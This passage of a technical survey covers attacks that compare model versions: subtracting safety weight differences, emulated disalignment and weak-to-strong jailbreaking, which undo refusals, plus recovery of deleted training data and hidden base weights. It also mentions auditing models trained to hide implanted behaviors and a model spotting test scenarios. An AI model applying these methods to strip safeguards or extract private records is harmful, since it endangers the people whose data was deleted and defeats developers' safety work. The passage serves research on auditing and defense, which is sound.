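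The repair can also make a model less safe. *EnchTable* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) found that RESTA lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 80.2% to 2.0% in a model fine-tuned for code and from 47.1% to 4.2% in one fine-tuned for mathematics, but raised it from 8.3% to 23.3% in a medical model. The paper's own method aims to separate the safety vector better from other abilities when extracting it, then scales the vector to limit interference with the task. This method lowered the medical model's rate to 0.2%.

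Wu and colleagues' method also requires the model from before the specialized fine-tuning. If a company fine-tuned its specialized model directly from a base model, the defender needs that base model.

### Subtracting the difference from a related model

If adding a safety difference can repair a specialized model, subtracting it might remove that model's refusals. This would give the attacker a new model, whereas subtracting the full difference from the original finished model only gives back the model they already have.

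Suppose someone fine-tunes the safety-trained model from the earlier example for medical work, and the weight moves from 2.3 to 2.35. If an attacker subtracts the 0.3 difference between the safety-trained model and the base model, the result is 2.05, which is the base model plus the medical change, with most of the general instruction tuning lost. With an unmitigated model, the attacker could subtract only 0.1 and get 2.25, which keeps both the instruction tuning and the medical change. An unmitigated model would therefore be more useful to the attacker than a base model.

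There is good evidence that weight differences can carry over between related models. Huang and colleagues added their weight difference to several models derived from Llama 2 and Mistral. Shahriar and colleagues took the medical weight difference from their instruction-tuned model and applied it to a version that also had safety training. As they raised the strength of the added difference from −1 to 1, the preference for expert answers increased by 0.81, while the preference for safe answers varied by only 0.11.

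These experiments transferred chat behavior or expertise, and the repairs above added safety. Apparently no one has published an experiment that subtracts a safety difference from a related model to make it comply with harmful requests. Because the repairs succeeded, this would plausibly work to some extent, but the failures on medical models suggest that it could also damage the specialized ability the attacker wants.

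The two models must also have weight matrices of the same shape. The difference between the base and finished versions of Qwen3 8B, for example, can't be subtracted from the larger Qwen3 32B, which has no public base model. Directions in a model's activations are a little easier to transfer between models. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports that a safety direction from Qwen2.5 32B made the 14-billion-parameter version safer, and that a direction from the smaller model did the same for the larger one, because their activations have the same width. But researchers find such directions by running the finished model, so this transfer doesn't require a pre-safety model.

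Even if subtraction from a related model works, it may save an attacker little effort. Specialized models have often already lost many of their refusals. For example, the Llama 2 model that Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned for code with LoRA answered 46.4% of harmful questions before any attack. The attacker can also fine-tune the specialized model directly. An attacker who prefers to subtract weights can use 100 examples to turn the finished model into an unsafe substitute for the unmitigated one, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did.

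## Comparing the two models' outputs

Subtracting the full weight difference from the safety-trained model only recovers the base model. An attacker can also run the two models side by side, without changing either model's weights, and combine their probabilities for each next token. Researchers have measured that this combination can comply with harmful requests more often than either model alone. They apparently haven't made the same measurement for weights moved past the base model by subtracting more than the full difference.

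### Safety training as an implied reward

The method comes from a standard way of describing reinforcement learning. Suppose a reward $r(x,y)$ gives a high value to good answers $y$ to a request $x$. The developer wants a model $p$ that earns a high reward but stays close to the base model $p_B$, so training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(x,y)] - D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_B).$$

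A constant normally sets the size of the penalty. To keep the notation short, assume that the scale of $r$ already includes it. Now define

$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{p_B(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p_B(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r = \ln(p^*/p_B) + \ln Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\ln Z(x) - D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible model is $p^*$. If training reached this optimum, the safety-trained model $p_S$ is $p^*$, and

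$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_S(y\mid x)}{p_B(y\mid x)} + \ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given request, so the log-ratio of the two models ranks the answers in the same order as the reward. Anyone with both models can calculate this ratio without knowing the developer's reward. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) credit this result to Rafailov and colleagues' work on direct preference optimization and use it to build an attack.

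The implied reward is only an abstraction, because real training includes supervised stages and rarely reaches an exact optimum. Like the weight difference, it reflects instruction tuning as well as safety training. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the implied reward tracks safety by comparing its values for safe and harmful answers to the same harmful requests. In all four model families they tried, the harmful answers tended to get lower values. Their plots show only the lowest 15% of values, so it's hard to tell how much the two groups overlap elsewhere.

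### Reversing the sign

An attacker wants the opposite of a safety reward. Maximizing $-\alpha r$ with the same penalty, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the reversal, gives

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_B(y\mid x)\,e^{-\alpha r(x,y)} \;\propto\; \frac{p_B(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha}}{p_S(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

A strength of 0 gives the base model, and a strength of −1 gives the safety-trained model. Positive strengths continue the line from the safety-trained model past the base model.

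Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, complying and refusing. The base model complies with probability 0.40 and the safety-trained model with probability 0.05. The log-ratio is $\ln(0.05/0.40) \approx -2.08$ for complying and $\ln(0.95/0.60) \approx 0.46$ for refusing. At a strength of 1, the reversed model gives complying a weight of $0.40^2/0.05 = 3.2$ and refusing a weight of $0.60^2/0.95 \approx 0.38$, so it complies with probability

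$$\frac{3.2}{3.2 + 0.38} \approx 0.89.$$

Safety training divided the odds of complying by about 12.7, and the reversal multiplies the base model's odds by the same factor. At half strength, the reversal would give a 0.70 probability of complying.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Zhou and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time. Both models process the request and the answer so far, the formula combines their probabilities for the next token, and the chosen token is added to the answer. This only approximates the distribution over whole answers. The method requires no training, but the attacker has to run two models for every token, and both must use the same vocabulary.

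### What the 2024 experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested four families of models, all from 2023, so the results are dated. Three of the families pair a base model with a finished one. In the fourth, the earlier model is Alpaca, which has no safety mitigations.

The queries came from three public datasets, with 200 harmful and 200 safe ones from each. One automatic classifier classified each answer alone, and another classified it together with the query. The table shows the average percentage of answers they flagged as harmful. In the first two columns, the model had only an instruction to behave maliciously. In the third, the researchers contrasted two copies of the pre-safety model, one with a malicious instruction and one with a benign instruction in place of the safety-trained model.

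| Family | Safety-trained model | Pre-safety model | Pre-safety model contrasted with itself | Both models contrasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral | 11.1 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 9.0 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

The full method had the highest rate of harmful responses in 43 of 48 comparisons. Zhou and colleagues say it doubled the harmfulness of the pre-safety models, and they describe the attack as using a safety-trained model to make a pre-safety model more harmful.

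That is nearly the reverse of asking what the base model adds for someone who already has the finished one. For Llama 2, the rate rises by 34.9 percentage points from the first column to the last, and most of that rise doesn't require comparing the two models. Switching to the base model adds 19.2 points, contrasting the base model with itself adds another 6.7, and bringing in the safety-trained model adds the remaining 9.0.

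The averages also combine harmful and safe queries. For Llama 2, the four rates are 3.4%, 32.1%, 38.4% and 45.8% on harmful queries, and 0.9%, 10.6%, 17.6% and 28.3% on safe ones. So the full method increases the base model's rate by less than half on the queries an attacker would care about, and nearly triples it on safe queries, where a harmful answer is mostly a nuisance. Zhou and colleagues think this happens because the malicious instruction leads to a few harmful tokens early on, and both models then continue a harmful text.

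The first column is a very weak baseline for judging how much access to the base model adds. A malicious instruction barely affects Llama-2-7B-Chat, whereas fine-tuning on harmful examples made it comply with most requests in Qi and colleagues' tests. The requests and graders were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but fine-tuning is clearly the stronger baseline. The classifiers also didn't check whether the answers were correct or specific enough to use.

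### Why more strength eventually fails

Raising the strength made the models more harmful at first and then less so. This could be because the formula magnifies the ratio between a token's probabilities in the two models, even when both are tiny and there is no particular reason to expect safety training to have got their ratio right. For example, a sensible token might have a probability of 0.5 in both models, while a nonsensical one has 0.001 in the base model and 0.00001 in the safety-trained model. In the base model, the sensible token is 500 times as likely as the nonsensical one. At a strength of 1 it is only 5 times as likely, and at a strength of 2 the nonsensical token is 20 times as likely as the sensible one.

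Zhou and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, training seven models to different levels of safety from one base model. They reversed each one and compared the results with models they had trained directly to be harmful. Over most of the range, the safer the model had been, the more harmful its reversal was, and the reversals were more harmful than the directly trained models. This pattern did not hold for the safest models, whose reversals tended to give brief answers and were much less harmful than the directly trained models.

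The paper's central claim is that more safety work creates more potential for harm if someone reverses it. The experiment only partly supports this. It also doesn't show that reversal works better than the usual attack, which is to fine-tune a safety-trained model to stop refusing. The experiment didn't test that attack, because the directly trained models started from the base model.

### Whether it has to be the model's own base

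Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca share a vocabulary, so Zhou and colleagues could pair a chat model with a model other than its own base. At the same attack strength, the harmful rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 42.2% when paired with its own base model, 33.5% with the Llama 1 base model and 46.2% with Alpaca. Withholding the Llama 2 base model would not have stopped this attack, since an attacker could have used Alpaca and got a higher rate.

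A less capable substitute for the pre-safety model would presumably give less capable answers, because the formula starts from that model's probabilities and uses the other model only to push them away from safe behavior.

A related attack avoids this problem by starting from the strong finished model, so the attacker doesn't need that model's base version. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a pair of small models, one with refusals and one without. It multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio between the small models' probabilities. Most of the knowledge still comes from the large model, and the small pair steers the output away from refusals.

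*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) tested this approach on Llama 3.3 70B and on gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model. The small models without refusals were tampered versions of finished models, which other people had already published. On gpt-oss-120b, the plain ratio rule succeeded on fewer than 30% of harmful requests. A modified rule that limits how much rare tokens can gain succeeded about as often as the small tampered model alone, so the attack would be worthwhile only if the large model's answers were better.

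A test on harmless questions provides some evidence that combining models can improve answers. Lu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse mathematics, then corrected its outputs using a pair of 8-billion-parameter models. On medium-difficulty competition problems, the combination answered 55% correctly, compared with 37% for the small model without refusals and 52% for the large model before it learned to refuse. On easier school problems, they report that the combination came close to the performance of the large model after direct fine-tuning, which an attacker with the weights could do instead.

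The requirement that the two models share a vocabulary may also be weakening. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes the outputs of models with different vocabularies, although it does so to transfer safety from one model to another. The mixing can interfere with a model that is already safe. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on one set of jailbreak prompts by 10.2 percentage points.

In these newer tests, Lu and colleagues did not pair either large target with its own base model, which is the combination that matters most here, so we can't tell from their results what that base model would add. To find out, an experiment would need to contrast a current finished model with its own base and compare the result with fine-tuning the finished model. Testing a reasoning model would be especially useful, because small errors from combining the probabilities one token at a time could build up over a long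 chain of reasoning.

I suspect the gain would be small for refusals. Attacks on ordinary finished models already score around 0.9 on StrongREJECT, and a method prone to incoherent text is unlikely to gain the rest.

### The same contrast as a safeguard

Developers can use the log-ratio with its original sign to strengthen safety. Bach and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B by penalizing tokens at every step that the base model favored more than the safety-trained model did. This kept the output far from the base model's predictions throughout the answer, instead of mainly at the start. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behavior in reasoning models to the base model and uses this finding to make them safer while they run.

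A developer can also blend the two models' outputs to adjust how cautious the result is. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) notes that this doubles the computing resources needed, and instead trains a small add-on that reuses the base model's computations. These methods don't protect published weights, because an attacker would leave out the safety correction.

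### Amplifying a difference to find rare behavior

Comparing two models is also a way to audit them. Standard tests cover only the risks their designers have thought of, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, but a comparison with an earlier model can reveal a change nobody was looking for.

Aranguri and McGrath described one such method in 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The method works with logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities:

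$$\text{amplified} = \text{after} + \alpha\,(\text{after} - \text{before}).$$

Like emulated disalignment, this method extrapolates from the difference between the two models' outputs, but it goes past the later model instead of the earlier one. This exaggerates whatever the latest training changed.

Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When they then asked it for marriage advice, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful, but amplification raised this to 1 in 30. They also gave OLMo 2 1B the same mildly harmful request many times at different points in its final stage of reinforcement learning. The model refused all 50,000 times before that stage and complied about once in 100 times by the end. After only 5% of the training, it still never complied in 50,000 attempts without amplification, but complied once in 25 with it, so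 an auditor could have spotted the problem very early.

The method has also worked on a frontier model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot and with Claude Sonnet 4. Amplifying the difference made the responses blunter, and they identified artificial test scenarios as tests more often and sometimes earlier. Neither earlier model was a base model, so the comparison mostly avoided the effects of basic instruction tuning.

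Amplification makes a behavior easier to find but greatly overstates how common it is. Later methods try to recover the true rate. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen3 4B with those of a copy modified not to refuse. They measured how often the mixtures complied with harmful requests, using mixtures where compliance was common, then extended the trend to the original model. This method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to identify which requests the original model would occasionally comply with. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples with a different method, which draws answers from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and reweights them. Both methods need a less safe model, but they show that an auditor can make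 one from the finished model.

### Reversal on a newer model

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, applied the reversed contrast itself to Qwen3 8B. They fine-tuned the model to write more secure code, then reversed the change and continued past the starting model. In their main example, a correct answer compares two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. Two thousand samples from either the starting model or the fine-tuned one typically contained no failures. When they went past the starting model at their chosen strength, 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

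This is good evidence that the reversed contrast can still go well past the earlier model in a 2025 system. But the training was on short pieces of code, and the earlier model did not predate safety training. The reversal also didn't always produce the same kinds of failure as the fine-tuned model. On one longer programming task, none of the fine-tuned model's recorded failures appeared among the amplified samples. An attacker could have a similar problem if the reversal makes a model more harmful in ways that don't help with the attacker's task.

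Reichherzer and colleagues estimated failure rates from the amplified samples, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. As they point out, anyone who can run their method already has the less safe of the two models. This is only partly reassuring about misuse, because the method produces something less safe than either model.

### Reading the difference without generating text

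If training made a behavior only slightly more likely, amplifying the change enough to bring it out may make the text incoherent. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Diff Mining* by not generating text from the amplified model. They run both models over ordinary web text, record the tokens whose scores rose most from fine-tuning at each position, and list those that come up most often. For instance, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes gives higher scores to words about cakes even in unrelated passages.

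On a model with deliberately implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. An attacker could use a list of such tokens to look for subtle changes that the developer hadn't announced.

An auditor doesn't always need the earlier model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) contrasts a fine-tuned model's outputs with those of a reference model to bring out suppressed tokens. The method also worked when the researchers had no base model and instead used a reference model prompted to be safe. They tested it on *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models that have 14 kinds of implanted behavior among them and were trained not to confess to it.

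Implanted behaviors may be easier to find than the effects of normal training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) argues that models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject are unrealistically easy to detect. Kocher and colleagues therefore also tested models whose fine-tuning data included up to twice as much ordinary text. Their method still outperformed the earlier one, but even these models had learned much less than a base model does when it is trained into a finished assistant.

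## Comparing models before and after unlearning

Most of the attacks described so far are ways to get at knowledge that the safety-trained model still contains. If unlearning works, however, the earlier model contains knowledge that the later one lacks.

If a developer publishes a model before removing hazardous knowledge from it, an attacker can keep the earlier copy. How useful that copy is depends on whether the unlearning actually removed the knowledge and on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a dangerous skill can use the earlier model as it is, while one who wants to know which records the developer deleted may learn more by comparing the two versions.

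*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), divides unlearning into two kinds. Exact unlearning retrains a model, or the affected parts of it, without the unwanted data. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights of the existing model so that it resembles a retrained one, which takes much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

### Whether the knowledge is really gone

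Developers who want to remove hazardous knowledge from a large model generally use approximate methods. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested two of these methods, RMU and NPO, on Zephyr 7B, a 2023 model. RMU trains the model to produce noise internally when a prompt concerns a hazardous subject, while NPO lowers the probability of hazardous answers. For comparison, the researchers also used direct preference optimization to train a version to refuse questions on the same subjects.

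They assumed the attacker could change the unlearned model's weights and activations, and also had the original model or an equivalent. They note that an attacker could make an equivalent by fine-tuning the unlearned model until its protection fails. Some of their attacks used the original model, but most of their methods don't require it.

The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25% and the original model scored 64.4%. Directions are removed the same way as in the attacks on refusals. When the researchers tried two ways of finding the directions without the original model, the table shows the better result.

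| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing directions found with the original | 64.9 | 45.7 | 56.1 |
| Removing directions found without the original | 54.6 | 49.4 | 56.1 |

Using the original model improved the search for directions only against RMU, by about 10 percentage points. This is a strange way to use the original, which answers the questions just as well without any attack. It is more useful to compare the original with the best attack that doesn't need it. Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples left a gap of 2.8 points for RMU and 11.7 for NPO. Łucki and colleagues report that 1,000 such examples fully restored the hazardous capabilities in all three versions. The examples didn't cover the hazardous material, so the model must have kept the knowledge.

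These scores probably understate how much more useful the original model is to an attacker. The scoring counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability, even if the model could not write a sensible answer. Specially optimized text got around RMU and let the model hold a conversation again. But its answers were often wrong and overconfident, while an attacker with the original model has a working assistant immediately.

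Zephyr is an old model, but the problem persists. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites evidence that prompting, further training and even harmless fine-tuning can recover apparently forgotten behavior. Better removal might not slow recovery. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs examples in which a model contains no information about the excluded data, yet one step of fine-tuning restores the ability. These examples show that this can happen but are little guide to how often it does. Even after perfect removal, a copy from before unlearning may therefore save little work for an attacker who has suitable training data.

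Private records are different, because an attacker who doesn't have the deleted text cannot train the model on it.

### Recovering a deleted record from two versions

Suppose a company reports that its ten employees earn an average of $50,000. One employee asks the company to delete their record, and the average of the remaining nine is $48,000. Someone who has both averages can work out the deleted salary, which they couldn't do with only one. The ten salaries total $500,000 and the remaining nine total $432,000, so the deleted salary was $68,000.

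The calculation works only if nothing else changed. If the company had deleted two records and the remaining eight averaged 47, the two salaries would add up to 124, but nobody could tell what each one was. Rounding also matters. If the second average was actually between 47.5 and 48.5, the deleted salary was between 63.5 and 72.5.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, extend this idea to linear regression, which predicts an outcome $y$ as a weighted sum $x^\top\beta$ of a person's features $x$. Let $\beta^+$ be the weights trained on everyone and $\beta^-$ the weights after retraining without one person. Training minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$ on large weights. At the minimum,

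$$C\beta^+ = \sum_i x_i y_i, \qquad (C - xx^\top)\beta^- = \sum_i x_i y_i - xy,$$

where the sums include everyone, $x$ and $y$ belong to the deleted person, and $C = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = (y - x^\top\beta^-)\,x.$$

The right side is the deleted person's features multiplied by the later model's error on that person. Regression models usually include a constant feature equal to 1, so the entry for that feature equals the multiplier. If the left side is $(136, 4)$ and the second feature is the constant, dividing by 4 gives $(34, 1)$, so the person's first feature was 34. If the later model predicted that person perfectly, both sides would be zero and the attacker would learn nothing about the features.

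The attacker needs all the weights of both models and an estimate of $C$, which they can calculate from public data from the same population. The attack also assumes that the developer deleted one record and fully retrained the model. Under these conditions, Bertran and colleagues reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly from models that predicted income from US census survey data. When they attacked single linear models, they did barely better than chance at the much easier task of telling whether a given record was in the training data.

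For other kinds of models, the relationship is only approximate. The researchers could still closely reconstruct many deleted records from classifiers trained on the same survey, and they produced recognizable images from simple image classifiers. But their method did only about as well against one type of classifier with transformed inputs as picking the public record whose prediction changed most. They recommend differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model, usually by adding noise during training.

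### Deleted images in small neural networks

A neural network has no exact formula like the one above, but unlearning still changes its weights in a direction that depends on the deleted data. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the difference between the weights before and after unlearning to estimate the gradient that the deleted image would produce in training. They then search for an image whose gradient points in the same direction. This attack requires the weights of both versions, which a company hosting the model for someone else would have. A second attack only requires querying both versions, but it infers only the deleted image's label.

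Hu and colleagues tested the attacks mainly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, three standard collections of small images. When the developer deleted a single image by an approximate method that takes one step along the gradient, the main object was usually recognizable in the reconstruction. It usually wasn't recognizable after exact retraining, because randomness in the retraining also changes the weights. Some reconstructions from retrained models were recognizable when the training set had only 4 to 16 images. For 128 deletions at once, Hu and colleagues showed a few recognizable reconstructions, but they selected these from the full set.

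The paper reports a success rate for inferring labels but not for reconstructing images. For each of ten classes in turn, the researchers deleted some or all of that class's images from a set with about 50 images per class. Random guessing would identify the correct label 10% of the time.

| Share of the class deleted | Approximate unlearning | Exact retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 30% |
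| 50% | 100% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

Hu and colleagues also tried to protect the deleted images by adding noise to the update, by removing weights, and by fine-tuning the later model on 100 additional images. They treat a reconstruction as too blurred to be useful when its perceptual distance from the original reaches 0.5. They conclude that all three defenses work but heavily reduce the model's usefulness. In their averages, however, one fine-tuning setting reached 0.56 and left the model 6% more accurate than the undefended version. Adding noise never reached 0.5 on average, and removing weights reached it only when the model lost 41% of its accuracy.

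Additional training probably helps because the weight difference then includes changes other than the deletion. The same should apply to the difference between a base model and its finished version.

### Inferring who was in the training data

Some attackers only want to know whether a particular record was in the training data, which could be sensitive if, for example, the model was trained on patients with one disease. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, use the outputs of the model before and after unlearning to sort records into three groups: deleted, kept, and never used. Their attack uses the probability that each version gives to a record's correct label, which tends to fall for deleted records and stay high for kept ones. The attacker also needs similar data of their own to train imitation models and learn which changes are typical.

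The fairest baseline is to run a conventional attack on each version separately and then combine the two answers. On image classifiers that the developer had retrained, using both versions' outputs together raised the F1 score, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms, from 57% to 80% on CIFAR-100, from 83% to 93% on a larger image dataset, and from 44% to 59% on a third.

The paper also reports that deleting some records exposes those that remain. On the larger collection, a conventional attack identified 72.3% of the kept images using the original model and 86.4% using the retrained one. The new attack, which uses both models, identified 94.6%. These percentages cover only images that were kept, so an attack that called every image "kept" would score 100%. The F1 scores are better evidence that having both models helps the attack.

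Fu and colleagues repeated the test on a language model with 70 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify movie reviews or news articles. After retraining without 2% of the texts, the score for reviews was 74%, compared with 46% for the two separate attacks. The model is tiny and wasn't used to write text. It had also overfitted to its training reviews, with an accuracy of 99% on them and 46% on new ones, and the researchers found that overfitting makes the attack easier.

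### Extracting deleted text from language models

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence about language models in *Breaking the Gold Standard*. They used the models from before and after unlearning together to recover deleted text word for word. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on a collection of documents. To delete a randomly chosen 10% of the data, they went back to the pre-trained weights and fine-tuned again without it. This is exact unlearning with respect to the fine-tuning data, because the second model never saw the deleted documents during fine-tuning.

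The attack assumes that the earlier model's predictions are a blend of the later model's predictions $p_{\text{later}}$ and the distribution $q$ of the deleted text. For each next token,

$$p_{\text{earlier}} \propto p_{\text{later}}^{\,1-\lambda}\, q^{\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \propto \frac{p_{\text{earlier}}^{\,w}}{p_{\text{later}}^{\,w-1}}, \quad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

Since $w$ is greater than 1, this extrapolates from the later model's probabilities past the earlier model's, as emulated disalignment does with refusals. Suppose the earlier model gives a first word a probability of 0.40 and a second word 0.30, while the later model gives them 0.40 and 0.10, so both models prefer the first word. With $w = 3$, the first word gets a weight of $0.40^3/0.40^2 = 0.4$ and the second gets $0.30^3/0.10^2 = 2.7$. The attacker therefore chooses the second word, whose probability fell when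 the developer deleted the text. To avoid producing nonsense, the attack considers only words to which the earlier model gives a reasonably high probability.

Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the beginning of each deleted passage, usually its first half, and counted how often the attacker recovered the rest exactly. The table shows the percentages.

| Deleted text and model | Later model only | Earlier model only | Both |
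|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Invented biographies, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Invented biographies, Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers, Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Access to the earlier model helps a lot here. Someone with only the later model recovers almost nothing, and more attacks on that model would be unlikely to help, since its fine-tuning never included the text. For Llama 2, most of the gain comes from having the earlier model, not from comparing it with the later one. For Phi-1.5, comparing the two models recovers roughly two to three times as much as using the earlier model alone, except on the biographies, where the gain is smaller. In a test on synthetic medical records, the recovery rates were 0% with only the later model,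 14% with only the earlier model and 21% with both.

The comparison helped less when the earlier model had trained on the data more times and already reproduced much of it. Adding unrelated data to the later model's training, up to ten times as much as the deleted text, reduced the success rate only slightly. Adding enough noise to the training largely canceled the benefit of comparing the models, but the later model then did barely better than the pre-trained one on the data it was supposed to keep.

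These results don't show that a comparison would help an attacker recover dangerous knowledge. The biology papers came from the part of a hazardous-knowledge benchmark that covers general biology, and the attacker already had the start of each sentence. Exact wording matters for a patient's record, but someone who wants a skill can ask the earlier model directly. The deleted text also came from a small fine-tuning set, and no comparable test seems to exist for documents that a developer removed from the trillions of tokens used in pre-training.

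### Whether overwriting the old version helps

Attacks that compare two versions of a model don't work if the attacker never gets both. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* that this is usually the case, because a company that deletes data to comply with privacy law would typically replace the old model at once. They therefore design attacks that use only the later model, and report that these can often identify which class of images the developer removed.

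Their argument is reasonable for a model that stays on a company's servers, but only against attackers who arrive after the company replaces it. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who tried to extract data earlier may have saved the model's output probabilities and could use them once the new version appears.

Overwriting cannot work for weights that people have already downloaded, because the developer can replace the file on a website but not the copies on other people's computers. Wu and colleagues note that users of open-weight models often save earlier versions for fine-tuning, and *The Tokens Remember* (2026) notes more generally that owners lose control over how people use a model once they release its weights. Publishing the new version may make matters worse for the people whose data the developer deleted, because anyone who kept the old version can then compare the two.

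When unlearning happens therefore matters more than whether the developer overwrites the original model. People usually ask for their data to be deleted after a model is in use, but a developer can remove hazardous knowledge before the first release. Outsiders then don't have the earlier checkpoint unless the developer publishes it or someone steals it.

A defense for open weights has to assume that the attacker has both the original model and the unlearned one. *WARP* (2025) assumes this, and also that the attacker knows exactly how the developer carried out the unlearning. It tests whether an attacker can tell which records the developer deleted, but not whether dangerous skills remain.

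Keeping the earlier version of a language model secret may not conceal what the developer removed from it either. Some unlearning methods train the model to refuse questions about the forgotten subject, and these refusals reveal what the subject was. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) identified every forgotten person or other entity in their tests on three language models, and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. They used the data the developer had kept and ordinary queries to the later model, without needing the earlier one.

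## Recovering a base model that was never released

Keeping an earlier checkpoint secret only helps if nobody can rebuild it from the models the developer published. An attacker could try to recover the base model's exact weights, or just its behavior. Recovering the behavior means making a model that predicts text much as the base model did, even if its weights are different.

The base model's exact weights would be more valuable because they would still contain any knowledge that the developer removed later, and the attacker could subtract them from the finished model's weights to find what changed. But there is no obvious way to calculate them from one finished model. A weight that is 2.3 after safety training could equally well have been 2.0 or 2.25 before.

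### Exact weights from several related models

An attacker can calculate the weights of a hidden base model if several models have been made from it by sufficiently simple changes. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) demonstrated this for models fine-tuned with LoRA in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*. They assumed that the attacker has only the finished weights of these models, with each low-rank update already merged in.

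For a given weight matrix, let $W$ be the hidden original and $W_i'$ the version in sibling $i$. Each sibling equals $W + M_i$, where $M_i$ has a rank of at most $r$. The attacker looks for the matrices that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|W_i' - (W + M_i)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{rank}(M_i) \le r.$$

In other words, the attacker wants one shared matrix that reproduces every sibling once each gets its own low-rank correction.

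A small example shows why this can work. Take 3-by-3 matrices that are zero except on the diagonal, so the rank is the number of nonzero diagonal entries. The hidden matrix has the diagonal (5, 5, 5), and three siblings made by rank-1 changes have (6, 5, 5), (5, 6, 5) and (5, 5, 6). An attacker with only the first two siblings can't tell whether the source was (5, 5, 5) or (6, 6, 5), because each of these differs from both siblings in a single entry. The third sibling rules out (6, 6, 5) because the two differ in all three entries.

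The average of the siblings, about 5.33 in each position, is close to the source but wrong. Horwitz and colleagues use this average as their first guess. They find the best low-rank approximation to the difference between each sibling and the current guess, subtract these approximations from the siblings, and average again to get the next guess. In the example, the guess moves from 5.33 to 5.11 to 5.04, and continues toward 5. The attacker needs no training data and never has to run the models.

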